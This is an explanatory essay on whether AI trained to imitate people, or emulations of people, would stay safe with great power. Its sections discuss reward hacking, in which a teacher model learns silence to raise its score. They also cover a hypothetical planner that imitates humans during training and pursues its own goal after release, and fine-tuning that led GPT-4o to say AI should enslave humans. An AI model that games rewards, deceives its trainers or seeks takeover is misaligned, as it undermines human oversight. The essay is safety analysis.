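Developers can train a machine to imitate people without scanning a brain or working out which drives make people kind. If the machine perfectly predicted what the people it imitates would do, it would be as safe as they would be in the same situation. Real imitation learners make mistakes, usually learn from millions of people, and mostly go through further training that isn't imitation.

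### Would a good imitator exterminate humanity?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a machine trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A machine that took over the world and let everybody die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human. Since training pushes the machine to become indistinguishable from people, they argue, anyone who predicts that it will cause extinction needs an unusually careful argument.

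Cohen and Hutter answer six such arguments. One, from David Krueger, is that an imitator might learn the rule "achieve this goal in the best possible way" because it is often simpler than "achieve it as a human would". The best way to achieve almost anything might be to take over the world first. Cohen and Hutter reply that this rule doesn't fit the data. Even people who work extremely hard at something, such as making ever smaller computer chips, never take over the world first to make sure they succeed, and a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely notice that people don't do this.

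Another argument, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that a planner with its own goal could form inside the network, imitate people during training to avoid being changed, and pursue its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that, during training, this planner would only be approving the output of whatever part of the network actually imitates people, and approving output requires no intelligence. Each training step adjusts the network to predict better, so training would tend to turn the planner into something more useful. They admit that their answer isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

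The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that comes to believe it is a superintelligent AI in a story, and so acts out the takeover that readers of such stories expect. Cohen and Hutter point out that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of their writing wouldn't contain a working plan. Their argument seems right for extinction, but authors do know how fraud and blackmail work, and a machine playing a villain could commit those.

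Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to think that imitators won't wipe out humanity, but an imitator could meet that standard without being benign. People have killed and enslaved each other on an enormous scale, so a machine that did the same might be an accurate imitation. A system trained on the letters and newspapers of white Mississippians in 1850 would have defended slavery.

Vasco Grilo's forum post *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2024) shared an early version of the paper. In the comments, Matthew Barnett objected that no human has gained total control because none has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do with the ability. Grilo replied that few people even try to become that powerful. Someone with $10 million has little reason to take big risks for $10 trillion, because the extra money would hardly improve their life. A good imitator would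 share this lack of ambition, would gain power gradually as people do, and would exist alongside many others like it.

Barnett disagreed about how ambitious people are, and said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without others' consent if they could. He still expects imitators to be safe, but only because he doubts imitation will make them very powerful. He seems right that we can't conclude from history that people would refuse total control. The claim that very few would choose extinction is more convincing, since extinction would kill their own family and friends, but it doesn't rule out a machine that would take control and keep people alive.

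In the same discussion, Geoffrey Miller pointed out that some people want mass death, and that a machine could imitate them. Grilo answered that terrorists won't train the most powerful models. That is probably true, but developers who train a model on the whole internet also train it on what terrorists have written, unless they filter it out.

### What the mathematics guarantees

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* describes an imitator with provable limits on how badly it can go wrong. The imitator starts with many possible descriptions of the demonstrator, each with a weight, and adjusts the weights as it observes the demonstrator. At each step it uses only the descriptions that still have a fairly high weight. Its probability of taking a given action is the lowest probability that any of these descriptions assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it lets the demonstrator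 choose.

Suppose three descriptions remain, and the demonstrator has found a wallet. Under these descriptions, the probability that she returns it is 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the probability that she keeps it is 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The imitator will return the wallet with probability 0.80, keep it with probability 0.10, and ask her with the remaining probability of 0.10.

If the true description is one of the three, the imitator can't choose any action by itself more often than she would. Including the times when it asks, the probability of an action is at most (1 + θ) times hers, where θ is the chance of asking. These factors multiply over time. If θ is 1% at each of 1,000 steps, the product is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under her control could have a chance of up to about 2% under the imitator's.

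Safety therefore depends on how fast the imitator stops needing to ask, and the paper proves that θ shrinks towards zero. From this it derives a ceiling on the probability of any bad event. For very rare events the ceiling is roughly:

ceiling = t² × s / (ln(1/p))³

s = (number of possible actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

Here p is the event's probability under the demonstrator, t is the number of steps, and w is the true description's starting weight. The developers set the threshold α, and a smaller α makes the imitator consult more descriptions. The formula applies as long as the imitator consults the true description at every step, which has a probability of at least 1 − α/w.

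The ceiling falls to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. In a very easy case, with two possible actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.005 and 1,000 steps, the numerator is about 10¹⁵. For an event with a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening when the demonstrator acts, the denominator is only about 100,000, even with the smaller terms that the rough version leaves out. The ceiling is far above 100%, so the theorem rules nothing out in this case. The theorem proves that safe imitation is possible in principle, even for a machine that starts out knowing nothing about the demonstrator and can never start again after a mistake, but it can't be used to certify that a real system is safe.

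Such an imitator may do much better in practice than in the worst case. The paper simulates an employee of a travel agency who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who each leave if the recommendations start to look wrong. The imitator considered about half a million descriptions of her. Over 20 runs of roughly 12,000 recommendations each, it asked for help about 490 times per run on average, and no client left.

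The proof also requires the demonstrator's exact way of behaving to be on the imitator's list from the start, which the paper admits is often unrealistic. Developers must set α well below w, although they don't know w. The world must respond to an action the same way whoever chose it, but people may not treat a machine as they would treat her. She must also stay available to answer questions, and a machine running 1,000 times faster than a person would wait a subjective week for an answer that took her ten minutes.

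Asking the demonstrator what to do partly addresses Barnett's concern. Many descriptions of her would agree about her ordinary life but disagree about what she would do with absolute power, so this imitator would leave the decision to her. Its safety would then depend on what she would actually do, which her past may not show. A language model has no such mechanism, so in a situation unlike anything in its data, it still produces whatever seems most plausible.

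### A crowd of demonstrators

The theorem has one demonstrator, but a language model has millions. An ideal predictor of a crowd gives any piece of text the probability

P(text) = w₁P₁(text) + w₂P₂(text) + …

where w₁ is the first writer's share of the data and P₁(text) is the probability that this writer would produce the text. The predictor behaves as if it had picked one writer at random and stuck with that person to the end. This is true even though it produces one word at a time, because each new word has to fit with the words before it.

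Real systems may combine people differently. Suppose 1% of demonstrators act ruthlessly at every step and the others never do. The table shows what happens in a 100-step task.

| How the system combines its demonstrators | Runs with at least one ruthless step |
|---|---|
| It picks one whole character for each run | 1% |
| It picks a new demonstrator at every step | 63% |
| It always takes the most common action | 0% |

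If each run imitates one person's whole character, 1,000 independent runs will contain about ten dangerous ones, and the chance that they contain none is about one in 23,000. The other 990 runs might notice and stop the dangerous ones, as decent emulations might restrain a bad one, but only if they are in a position to do so.

Always taking the most common action looks much safer, and there is some evidence that it removes individual faults. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models on chess games by players rated 1,000 or lower. When the models chose only the most probable moves, they played at a level of about 1,500, apparently because players make different mistakes and choosing the most probable move works like a majority vote that cancels them out. This could also cancel out individual vices, but not a fault that most people in the group share, such as the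 Mississippians' support for slavery.

The system also infers from the text so far what kind of person is writing. Suppose 1% of writers are ruthless, and a conversation opens with a remark that ruthless writers are 20 times as likely to make as other writers are. The chance that the writer is ruthless rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.99), or about 17%. A second remark of the same kind raises it to about 80%. An unlucky or malicious opening can therefore make a ruthless character much more likely than the share of ruthless writers in the data would suggest.

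Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrated this uncertainty with the game of twenty questions in *Role play with large language models* (2023). A user asks a model to think of an object, then asks questions about it. If the user asks for the object and regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never settled on one. Similarly, a polite conversation may be consistent with both a kind character and a manipulative one, and the model may not have settled on either.

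We can't apply the 1% from surveys of psychopathy directly to a model trained on human text, because some people post thousands of times as much as others. A kind novelist may also write a convincing murderer, and a model that learns to predict the novel learns to imitate the murderer as well as the novelist. Villains are probably much more common in fiction than in life. However, developers can filter the training data, which nobody can do to a human population.

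If the machine imitated one carefully vetted person, the 1,000 runs would be either all safe or all dangerous, as with copies of a single donor, whereas a few would almost certainly be dangerous if it imitated the crowd. Vetting can improve the odds that the one person is safe. The theorem also applies more naturally to one person, because other people know how that person reacts and the person can answer questions.

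No one produces enough data to train a large language model on that person alone. People say about 16,000 words a day, or about 350 million words in sixty years. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is as much as tens of thousands of people say in that time. Developers would have to start with a model trained on many people's text and then adapt it to the chosen person, using interviews or diaries. Researchers have been trying to do this for social science, and call the results digital twins.

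### How well language models copy individuals

The best-known attempt to imitate individual people is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The original 2024 version reported that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

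A revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. Given only basic facts such as age, race and politics, Claude predicted 60.4% of answers correctly, hardly better than the 59.3% it would have got by always choosing the most common answer. Given the interview and the person's other survey answers, it predicted 72.8% correctly. The people repeated 79.5% of their answers two weeks later, so by this measure the simulations were quite close to the limit set by people's own consistency.

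The same people also played games for real money, including the dictator game, but the extra information didn't help the simulations predict their choices. The simulations' average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with only the basic facts, compared with 0.21 for the people themselves when they played again. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people to the choices that earn the most money. A simulation can apparently reproduce someone's opinions fairly well without reproducing how they treat a stranger. For copying moral dispositions, these worrying results matter more than the encouraging survey results, because the games are the only part of the study in which treating somebody well costs anything.

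Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got worse results with a broader test. They built digital twins of Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their digital twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On average, the digital twins' answers correlated with the people's at 0.20. Adult identical twins' scores on personality questionnaires correlate at about 0.5, although those scores are less noisy than single answers. The digital twins were 74.8% accurate on a scale where random answers scored 62.9%, but the same model with no information about the person scored 73.4%.

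A low average error can therefore be misleading. Someone who guesses that everyone is of average kindness will rarely be far wrong, but will miss every psychopath. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that predicted people's personalities from their writing. In many cases, the predictions stayed close to what is typical of people in general. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits.

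Peng and colleagues also found that the digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more likely than their originals to say that other people are fair and can be trusted, and seemed to give more socially desirable answers in general. A digital twin of a callous person might well behave better than the original, so a twin's good behaviour is weak evidence about the original's character, and perhaps about what the twin itself would do in a less familiar situation.

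### Where the variety goes

Some of the variety seems to be lost in the training that turns a raw predictor into an assistant. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, asked models to answer as particular respondents to the World Values Survey in 12 countries, and compared the SD of their answers with that of the real ones. Before that training, the answers of Llama 3.1 70B varied more than people's, with an SD 1.22 times as large. After the first stage, in which the model learns from examples of good responses, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

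Ziaei then trained one model further on the survey. It became the most accurate model, but kept only 50% of the human spread overall and 11% in Nigeria, compared with 70–87% in Western countries. Making the model's choice of words more random barely changed this.

The loss of variety could improve safety, because the most dangerous people are at the extremes. If a trait follows a bell curve and its SD halves while the average stays the same, the share of people more than two of the original SDs below average falls from one in 44 to about one in 32,000. But a model's survey answers may not match how it acts, and a model that seldom plays a ruthless person by default may still be able to when something prompts it.

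*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models exaggerate how closely people's attitudes follow their politics. In a large American survey, political views account for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the models' answers they account for 60–69%. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models. The paper concludes that the models turn groups into caricatures rather than blurring them together.

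The two findings are compatible, because a model that makes all conservatives alike and all liberals alike reduces the variety within each group and sharpens the contrast between them. Developers who tried to get a safe machine by asking for a good person would probably get the popular idea of one, with every trait that writers associate with goodness, instead of any actual person. A single bad trait could also bring a whole stereotype with it.

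### A bad character from a narrow lesson

Something like this happened in an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or power. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did.

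In another version, the users in the examples said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. The malicious answers almost disappeared even though the code was the same, so the flawed code alone can't have caused them. The training probably changed what kind of speaker the model predicts. Someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, unlike someone who helps a teacher with a demonstration. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside such a model that was also strong when the model processed quotations from villains. Training on a few hundred good examples restored the model's usual behaviour.

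The experiment suggests that training an assistant to be pleasant makes it less likely to act like the ruthless characters in its training data, but leaves it able to imitate them. Further training can unintentionally make that behavior likely again. An emulation of a decent donor might develop faults, but it hasn't learned to imitate many other people, so a small change has no such characters to bring out. Encouragingly, a small amount of good training reversed the effect, at least on the questions the researchers asked.

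### Today's models are not pure imitators

Developers first train a modern AI system to imitate people, then train it further with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the system tries many responses, and an automatic grader, a person or another model scores them. Training strengthens whatever scored well, whether or not any human would have done it. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover this second stage. They think long-term planners trained this way are far more dangerous than imitators, and that regulators should treat the two differently.

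Byrnes doubts that pure imitation could be enough for human-level ability. He argues in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a person who spends months on an unfamiliar field of mathematics changes their brain as they go, while an imitator's weights stay fixed after training. His critics reply that a model can write notes to itself, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write useful ones. If they are right, the ability would still come partly from reinforcement learning, so evidence about the safety of pure imitators wouldn't automatically apply to that model.

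Developers try to keep some of the safety of imitation by penalising the system for straying from the original imitator, which they call the base model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence:

KL = Σ π(x) × ln(π(x)/β(x))

The sum covers every possible response x, where π(x) is its probability in the newly trained system and β(x) is its probability in the base model. If the new system always does something that the base model would do with probability β, the penalty is ln(1/β). The penalty is infinite for anything the base model would never do, so the method seems to rule out really inhuman behaviour.

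Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, explain why a machine that imitates people can be less safe than they are. In a new situation, the base model can't predict with certainty what people would do, so it gives some probability to things they would never do. Reinforcement learning can find those things and make them certain. Making a behaviour with a one-in-22,000 chance certain incurs a penalty of only 10 for departing from the base model, and the penalty is 20 for a behaviour with a chance of one in 485 million.

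Simple behaviours incur an especially small penalty, because a good predictor gives more weight to simple explanations, and "do whatever gets the highest score" is very simple. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal predictor, the penalty for switching to a nearly score-maximising strategy after some unprecedented event depends mostly on the length of the shortest program that can define the score and describe the event. It doesn't depend on how good the demonstrators were. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and this takes an extraordinarily long time. Nobody can build the ideal predictor, so the proof doesn't describe current systems, but it is a warning about where improving prediction leads.

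They also tested part of the idea on a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher scored higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which evidently scored better than the replies the teacher would otherwise have got. With a penalty limit of 20, most of the penalty came from the first few silences, and later ones added almost none. Another AI model compared the transcripts and preferred the original teacher 89% of the time.

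The trained system's silence was harmless, but hardly any human teacher would respond to a student that way, so a survey of teachers' behavior wouldn't have predicted it. The system stayed fairly close to the imitation of people but was much further from real people. Cohen and colleagues suggest penalizing the system for departing from the cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which would rule out anything the demonstrator might never do. If the true demonstrator is on the imitator's list of possible demonstrators, a system that stays close to the imitator must stay at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator, and it would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

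## Would a decent person remain safe with vastly more power?

The cautious imitator would leave its hardest decisions to the demonstrator, and an emulation would decide much as its donor would. Either way, everyone's safety would depend on how a person behaves with far more power than anyone has ever had, perhaps with nobody able to check on them.

Power might make people behave worse. Psychologists have run experiments on this, and there is some historical evidence too. But even a donor whose character never changed could be a problem. No two people have exactly the same values, and a difference that hardly matters between neighbours might matter enormously if one of them could remake the world. Nobody can test this directly, so the case for worrying about it rests mostly on argument.

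### Power over other people's pay

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave 162 randomly chosen Swiss business students control over other students' pay. By default, the leader got 220 points, which were worth money, and each follower got 190. Leaders could keep this split, give up 10 points so that each follower got 20 more, or take an extra 50 points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, to take an extra 150 points, which cost the followers 180 in total. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. The followers were in the same room, but nobody knew who was leading whom.

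In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows the share of leaders in each study who took extra money at their followers' expense.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
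| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

More options made leaders more selfish in both studies, but having more followers did so only in the Swiss one. Even that effect may not be due to power. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each, which may have felt less unkind.

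The fourth option has a similar problem, because it tripled the prize. In the repeat study, 25% of leaders with three options took extra money, compared with 51% of those with four, and 22% took the new option. Someone might refuse to cheat a stranger for €2.50 and do it for €7.50 without any change of character. So we can't tell from these experiments whether power changed the leaders or just made selfishness more profitable, and either would be worrying for anyone choosing a mind to copy.

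Bendahan and colleagues then followed 168 leaders over 15 rounds. Before the game, they asked all the students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone this result. They gave 72 of the leaders, again picked at random, two more followers starting in the sixth round and the more profitable option starting in the eleventh.

Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those with ordinary power never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with extra power. Extra power made a large difference, but about half of those without it also broke a rule they had just endorsed.

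Leaders who scored high on a questionnaire about honesty started out less selfish, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of extra power. The study included so few leaders that the researchers could easily have missed some protection. If the result is right, though, an honest donor would start out less selfish than others but still become more selfish with more power.

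Power also had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone, but that doesn't yet justify choosing donors by their hormones. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* found no link between testosterone and sharing in the dictator game among a large group of young adults, though it didn't vary how much power they had.

### Who is watching?

Most experiments on power don't give participants real control over anyone. Participants remember a time when they were in charge, or play a manager, and then have a chance to help someone. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results of this sort from 14,871 people. On average, feeling powerful had no clear effect on how much people helped, gave or cooperated.

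But it seemed to matter a lot whether other people could see what participants did. Those who felt powerful were 0.75 SDs more helpful than the rest when others could see, and 0.37 SDs less helpful when nobody could, although the margin of error for the second result just includes zero. Feeling powerful also made people respond better to appeals that stressed what the helper would gain, but not to appeals that stressed other people's needs. This suggests that powerful people care about looking generous. However, only 23 of the 106 results came from experiments that made it clear whether others could see.

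Wang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, also found that an audience matters. They showed 140 people either a film meant to arouse a desire for power or a nature documentary, then asked them to share money with a girl in need. The film's effect on giving depended on whether the experimenter was present. In the study by Giurge and colleagues, the effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included 14 leaders from very small sessions, where people could more easily guess who was who.

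*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), the largest review of the subject, pooled 432 papers with almost 270,000 participants. It found that power is associated with less inhibited behaviour, mainly because it changes how people feel. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), the review suggests that power amplifies whatever traits leaders already have. If so, power would reinforce a kind donor's kindness, but it would also make a cruel donor more dangerous. Similarly, *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than power does.

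We can use the 0.37 SDs to see roughly how unchecked power might change the estimate that 1% to 10% of adults would be unsafe to copy. If such power lowered everyone's benignness score by 0.37 SDs and the threshold for danger stayed the same, the 1% would become 2.5% and the 10% would become 18%. If the effect were twice as large, the figures would be 5.6% and 29%. Even then, a donor at +2 SDs would remain far above the threshold, so choosing the donor carefully would still help a great deal.

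The real effect could be far larger, because remembering a time when you were in charge is very different from ruling the world. It could also be smaller, since some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected and acted accordingly.

### The record of rulers

Rulers have had real power, sometimes for decades. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that dictators with narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, brought about some of the worst catastrophes in history. They fear that similar people could do even more harm with advanced AI or brain emulation. Their proposals include research on tests for malevolence that people can't fake.

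These men are poor evidence that power corrupts, because they fought hard to get it. In *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the research, Rachel Sturm and John Antonakis point out that people who are already corrupt may seek power, so a study of people who have it can't easily separate cause from effect. Suppose that 1% of people are malevolent, and that each is 30 times as likely as other people to become a dictator, because they want power more and are willing to kill for it. About 23% of dictators would then be malevolent even if power had never changed anybody.

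Hereditary monarchs are a better sample, since most of them got their power by birth. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has pointed out that one of them, Leopold II of Belgium, ruled two countries in completely different ways. In Belgium he needed the consent of ministers and a parliament, and during his reign the country extended the vote and restricted child labour. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, where practically nobody could stop him. His agents forced people to collect rubber by taking hostages, burning villages and killing those who resisted. Many historians think the population fell by millions.

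Leopold was the same man in Belgium and the Congo, so his character can't explain why he ruled them so differently. The lack of any check on him in the Congo must explain much of the difference. Racism presumably explains some of the rest, since he might not have treated Belgians the way he treated the Congolese even if he could. A committee that had studied only his conduct in Belgium might have approved him as a fairly ordinary king.

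There are encouraging cases too. George Washington gave up command of his army in 1783 and the presidency in 1797, when he could probably have held on to both. But he also owned more than a hundred people, and spent his life dominating those his society had taught him not to count. Neither man's case shows how common such people are, but both are reasons not to judge a donor only by how he treats people who can resist him.

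### Restraint when nobody can check

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes presents a debate between a pessimist and an optimist about whether Approval Reward would still restrain a brain-like AI that became far more powerful than people.

The pessimist thinks that people are honest largely because they might get caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody could discover, so it wouldn't picture anyone finding out. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. On this view, approval produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power, who can shame each other.

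The optimist replies that the pride people learn from this drive doesn't need a real audience. Some people try to live up to what Jesus would think of them, or even a cartoon character, who can't be brainwashed. Byrnes notices that he hates the idea of getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right, which suggests that he cares more about being honest than about being liked.

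This difference matters a great deal in a powerful mind, because a selfish AI that only feared getting caught would wait to act until it had a very good plan.

The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly humble. Lee is a debatable example because he had to win elections and his government held some opponents for years without trial.

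Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a mind that has developed in the right way. The dictator games partly support both sides. Secrecy cut giving by about half in the experiments by Hoffman and colleagues, so concern for reputation apparently explained much of the generosity and something else explained the rest, at least when the stakes were a few dollars.

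The pessimist thinks even real pride in one's honesty might need occasional reminders from other people. Byrnes describes a dilemma that makes this hard to fix. If an AI keeps learning from people's reactions, new technology will eventually create situations in which those reactions are a bad guide to what people really want. If it stops, its old lessons may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes leans towards letting it keep learning, because people already live that way.

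An emulation would face the same dilemma. It could either spend thousands of subjective years away from ordinary people or stay in touch with people it could easily manipulate.

### When small differences in values grow

Even if power leaves the donor's character unchanged, the donor may not be safe. Yudkowsky has argued that value is "fragile", meaning that a mind with almost the right values could still produce a worthless future if it pursued them hard enough. For example, a mind that cared about everything people care about except avoiding boredom might replay one wonderful experience for ever.

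The argument depends on someone searching an enormous range of possibilities for the best one. Two sets of values can agree closely about familiar choices, such as whether to feed a hungry child. But the best possible future according to one set may be so unfamiliar that the two no longer agree, and the other set may rank it no higher than a future picked at random.

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky's reasoning about AI also seems to apply to most humans. People's values differ, and the argument includes no threshold below which a difference is safe. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be quite happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, so by Yudkowsky's standards they would, with enough power, destroy nearly everything of value.

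Carlsmith's clearest example is two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Suppose the world contains 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. The classical utilitarian scores it at 90, and the negative utilitarian at −10. A medicine that prevents 5 units of suffering raises both scores by 5, so the two could work for the same charity. But a lifeless world scores 0 on both views, which is much worse than 90 for the classical utilitarian and better than −10 for the negative utilitarian. With enough power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with happiness, while the negative utilitarian would end all life in it.

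The problem extends beyond utilitarians. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace people with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, and the Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God. Each would consider the other's future a terrible loss.

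Thinking harder might not make such people's values converge, because nothing exposes slightly wrong values the way failed predictions eventually expose false beliefs about the world. AI researchers worry that a machine with messy, conflicting motives will make them consistent in some unpredictable way. Human motives are like this too, as Carlsmith notes, and Bostrom's emulations, with fifty thousand years to think, would have plenty of time to change theirs in the same way.

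Carlsmith doesn't accept the argument's extreme conclusion, that you can trust nobody except yourself, and not even yourself after a book has changed your mind. He thinks that a great many people would do far better with the universe than a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. He concludes instead that people have never lived together by sharing exactly the same values. They have relied partly on a balance of power, so nobody has to find out what their neighbour would do as dictator of the universe. A balance wouldn't be enough by itself, because people would probably do badly if every powerful mind were indifferent to human welfare, however evenly those minds shared the power.

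A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that if adding powerful beings with different values to the world is always bad for you, then population growth must be bad for you too, since every baby reduces your share of the world's power. Yet people are probably better off in a world of eight billion than in one of 800 million. This is a good reply to the claim that different values are dangerous in themselves, but it works because other people trade with you and mostly obey the law, which a mind strong enough to ignore everybody might not do.

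The argument is also weaker for our purposes than it looks, because a mind can be benign without having ideal values. A negative utilitarian who thinks an empty universe would be best, but who would never kill anyone to get it, is safe to live with. This refusal to force one's ideals on other people is what protects everybody else. A good test of a donor would therefore measure what they would refuse to do for a cause they believed in. The kidney donors in the study by Amormino and colleagues did well on a similar test, in that they were no more willing than anyone else to harm some people to benefit a larger number.

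### Are human values really so fragile?

People might come to agree if they thought for long enough. The two utilitarians, for example, might discover that one of them had made a mistake. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. The evidence isn't encouraging either, since philosophers still disagree about ethics after more than two thousand years and national values have been moving further apart. Perhaps people need much longer, or much better conditions for thinking, but a powerful person might not reflect at all.

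Another possibility is that most human wants are modest. People want comfort, friends, respect and a good life for their children, and one rich planet could supply all of these. Someone who controlled a galaxy might satisfy every selfish wish with a tiny part of it and leave the rest to others or to good causes.

Economists often make the slightly different assumption that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Someone like this is cautious about risk but always wants more. Suppose a gamble would multiply a person's wealth by a thousand if it succeeded, but wipe out 99.9% of it if it failed. Someone who valued every dollar equally would take the gamble even if the chance of success were only about 0.1%, while someone who valued every doubling equally would need a chance above 50%. If success were certain, both would take it. Ordinary people may therefore leave the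 world alone partly because trying to conquer it is so likely to fail, and a superintelligent copy might not be held back by that risk.

Some people also want power for its own sake. In a game designed by Pikulina and Tergiman for *Preferences for Power*, a substantial fraction of players accepted lower pay in return for power over what others received, with no other benefit to themselves. No amount of wealth would satisfy that desire, because it requires other people to have less control over their own lives.

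*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) is the most direct reply to Yudkowsky. Grace argues that human values are a region rather than a point. Different people's values fall in different parts of it, and even one person's values might end up in different places depending on how their thinking happened to go. If an AI's values were somewhere in that region, leaving the future to it would be no worse for you, on average, than leaving it to some other human.

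Grace also questions whether small errors in values are so dangerous. Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of human values, such as the dislike of boredom. She compares this to a child drawing a face and leaving out the nose. AI systems trained on many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, and their mistakes are mostly too small to notice. She can't think of a slight difference in values, such as caring a little too much about satisfaction and too little about joy, that would obviously lead to catastrophe.

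Grace is probably right about small differences, but some people lack an essential part of human values, as psychopaths lack concern for others. Copying could introduce more such gaps if engineers left out a drive or got a receptor wrong. When choosing a mind to copy, it is therefore more important to make sure that nothing essential is missing than to find someone with exactly the right values.

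Grace also argues that slightly different values might do little harm because the danger is greatest in a mind that takes every opportunity to get more of what it wants, and no real mind is that consistent. Byrnes's optimist similarly notes that people like pleasure but don't force their neighbours into machines that would supply it. If engineers altered a copy to pursue its goals more efficiently, it might lose some of the protection this inconsistency provides.

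### A human dictator or an AI dictator?

If AI makes it possible to take over the world, either a human or an AI might do it. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. Many people assume it would be better, since even a bad human shares most human values.

Davidson observes that current AI systems are kinder and more patient than most people. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. Developers can try to reward an AI only for good behaviour, and can watch it much more closely than any parent watches a child. But Davidson also thinks we know much less about the values of future AIs than about those of people. An AI might turn out much better or much worse than a typical human.

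Davidson gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the argument. Suppose we score the goodness of values so that humans average 0, with an SD of 1. AIs average 1, with an SD of 3 because we know so little about them. Then 63% of AIs have better values than the average human. But 16% of AIs score below −2, which is only one SD below their average, compared with 2.3% of humans. Someone who mainly wants to avoid disaster should therefore prefer a random human, even though a random AI would probably have better values.

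The result depends almost entirely on the assumed spread, as the table shows.

| Assumed SD for AIs that average 1 | Share of AIs below −2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 16% |

At an SD of 1.5, the AIs are exactly as risky as humans, and below that they are safer. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

The human SD describes how much real people differ, which psychologists can measure, while the AI SD mostly describes our ignorance about machines that don't exist yet, so better research could reduce it. If 100 AIs came from the same training, they might well be all safe or all dangerous, like copies of a single donor, so it would be misleading to picture 16 of them as dangerous.

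The comparisons so far are between a random human and a random AI, but people who take over the world aren't a random sample of humans. If every human and AI scoring below −2 seized power and no others did, the humans in power would average −2.4 and the AIs −3.6, so counting only those who seize power would make the AIs look even worse.

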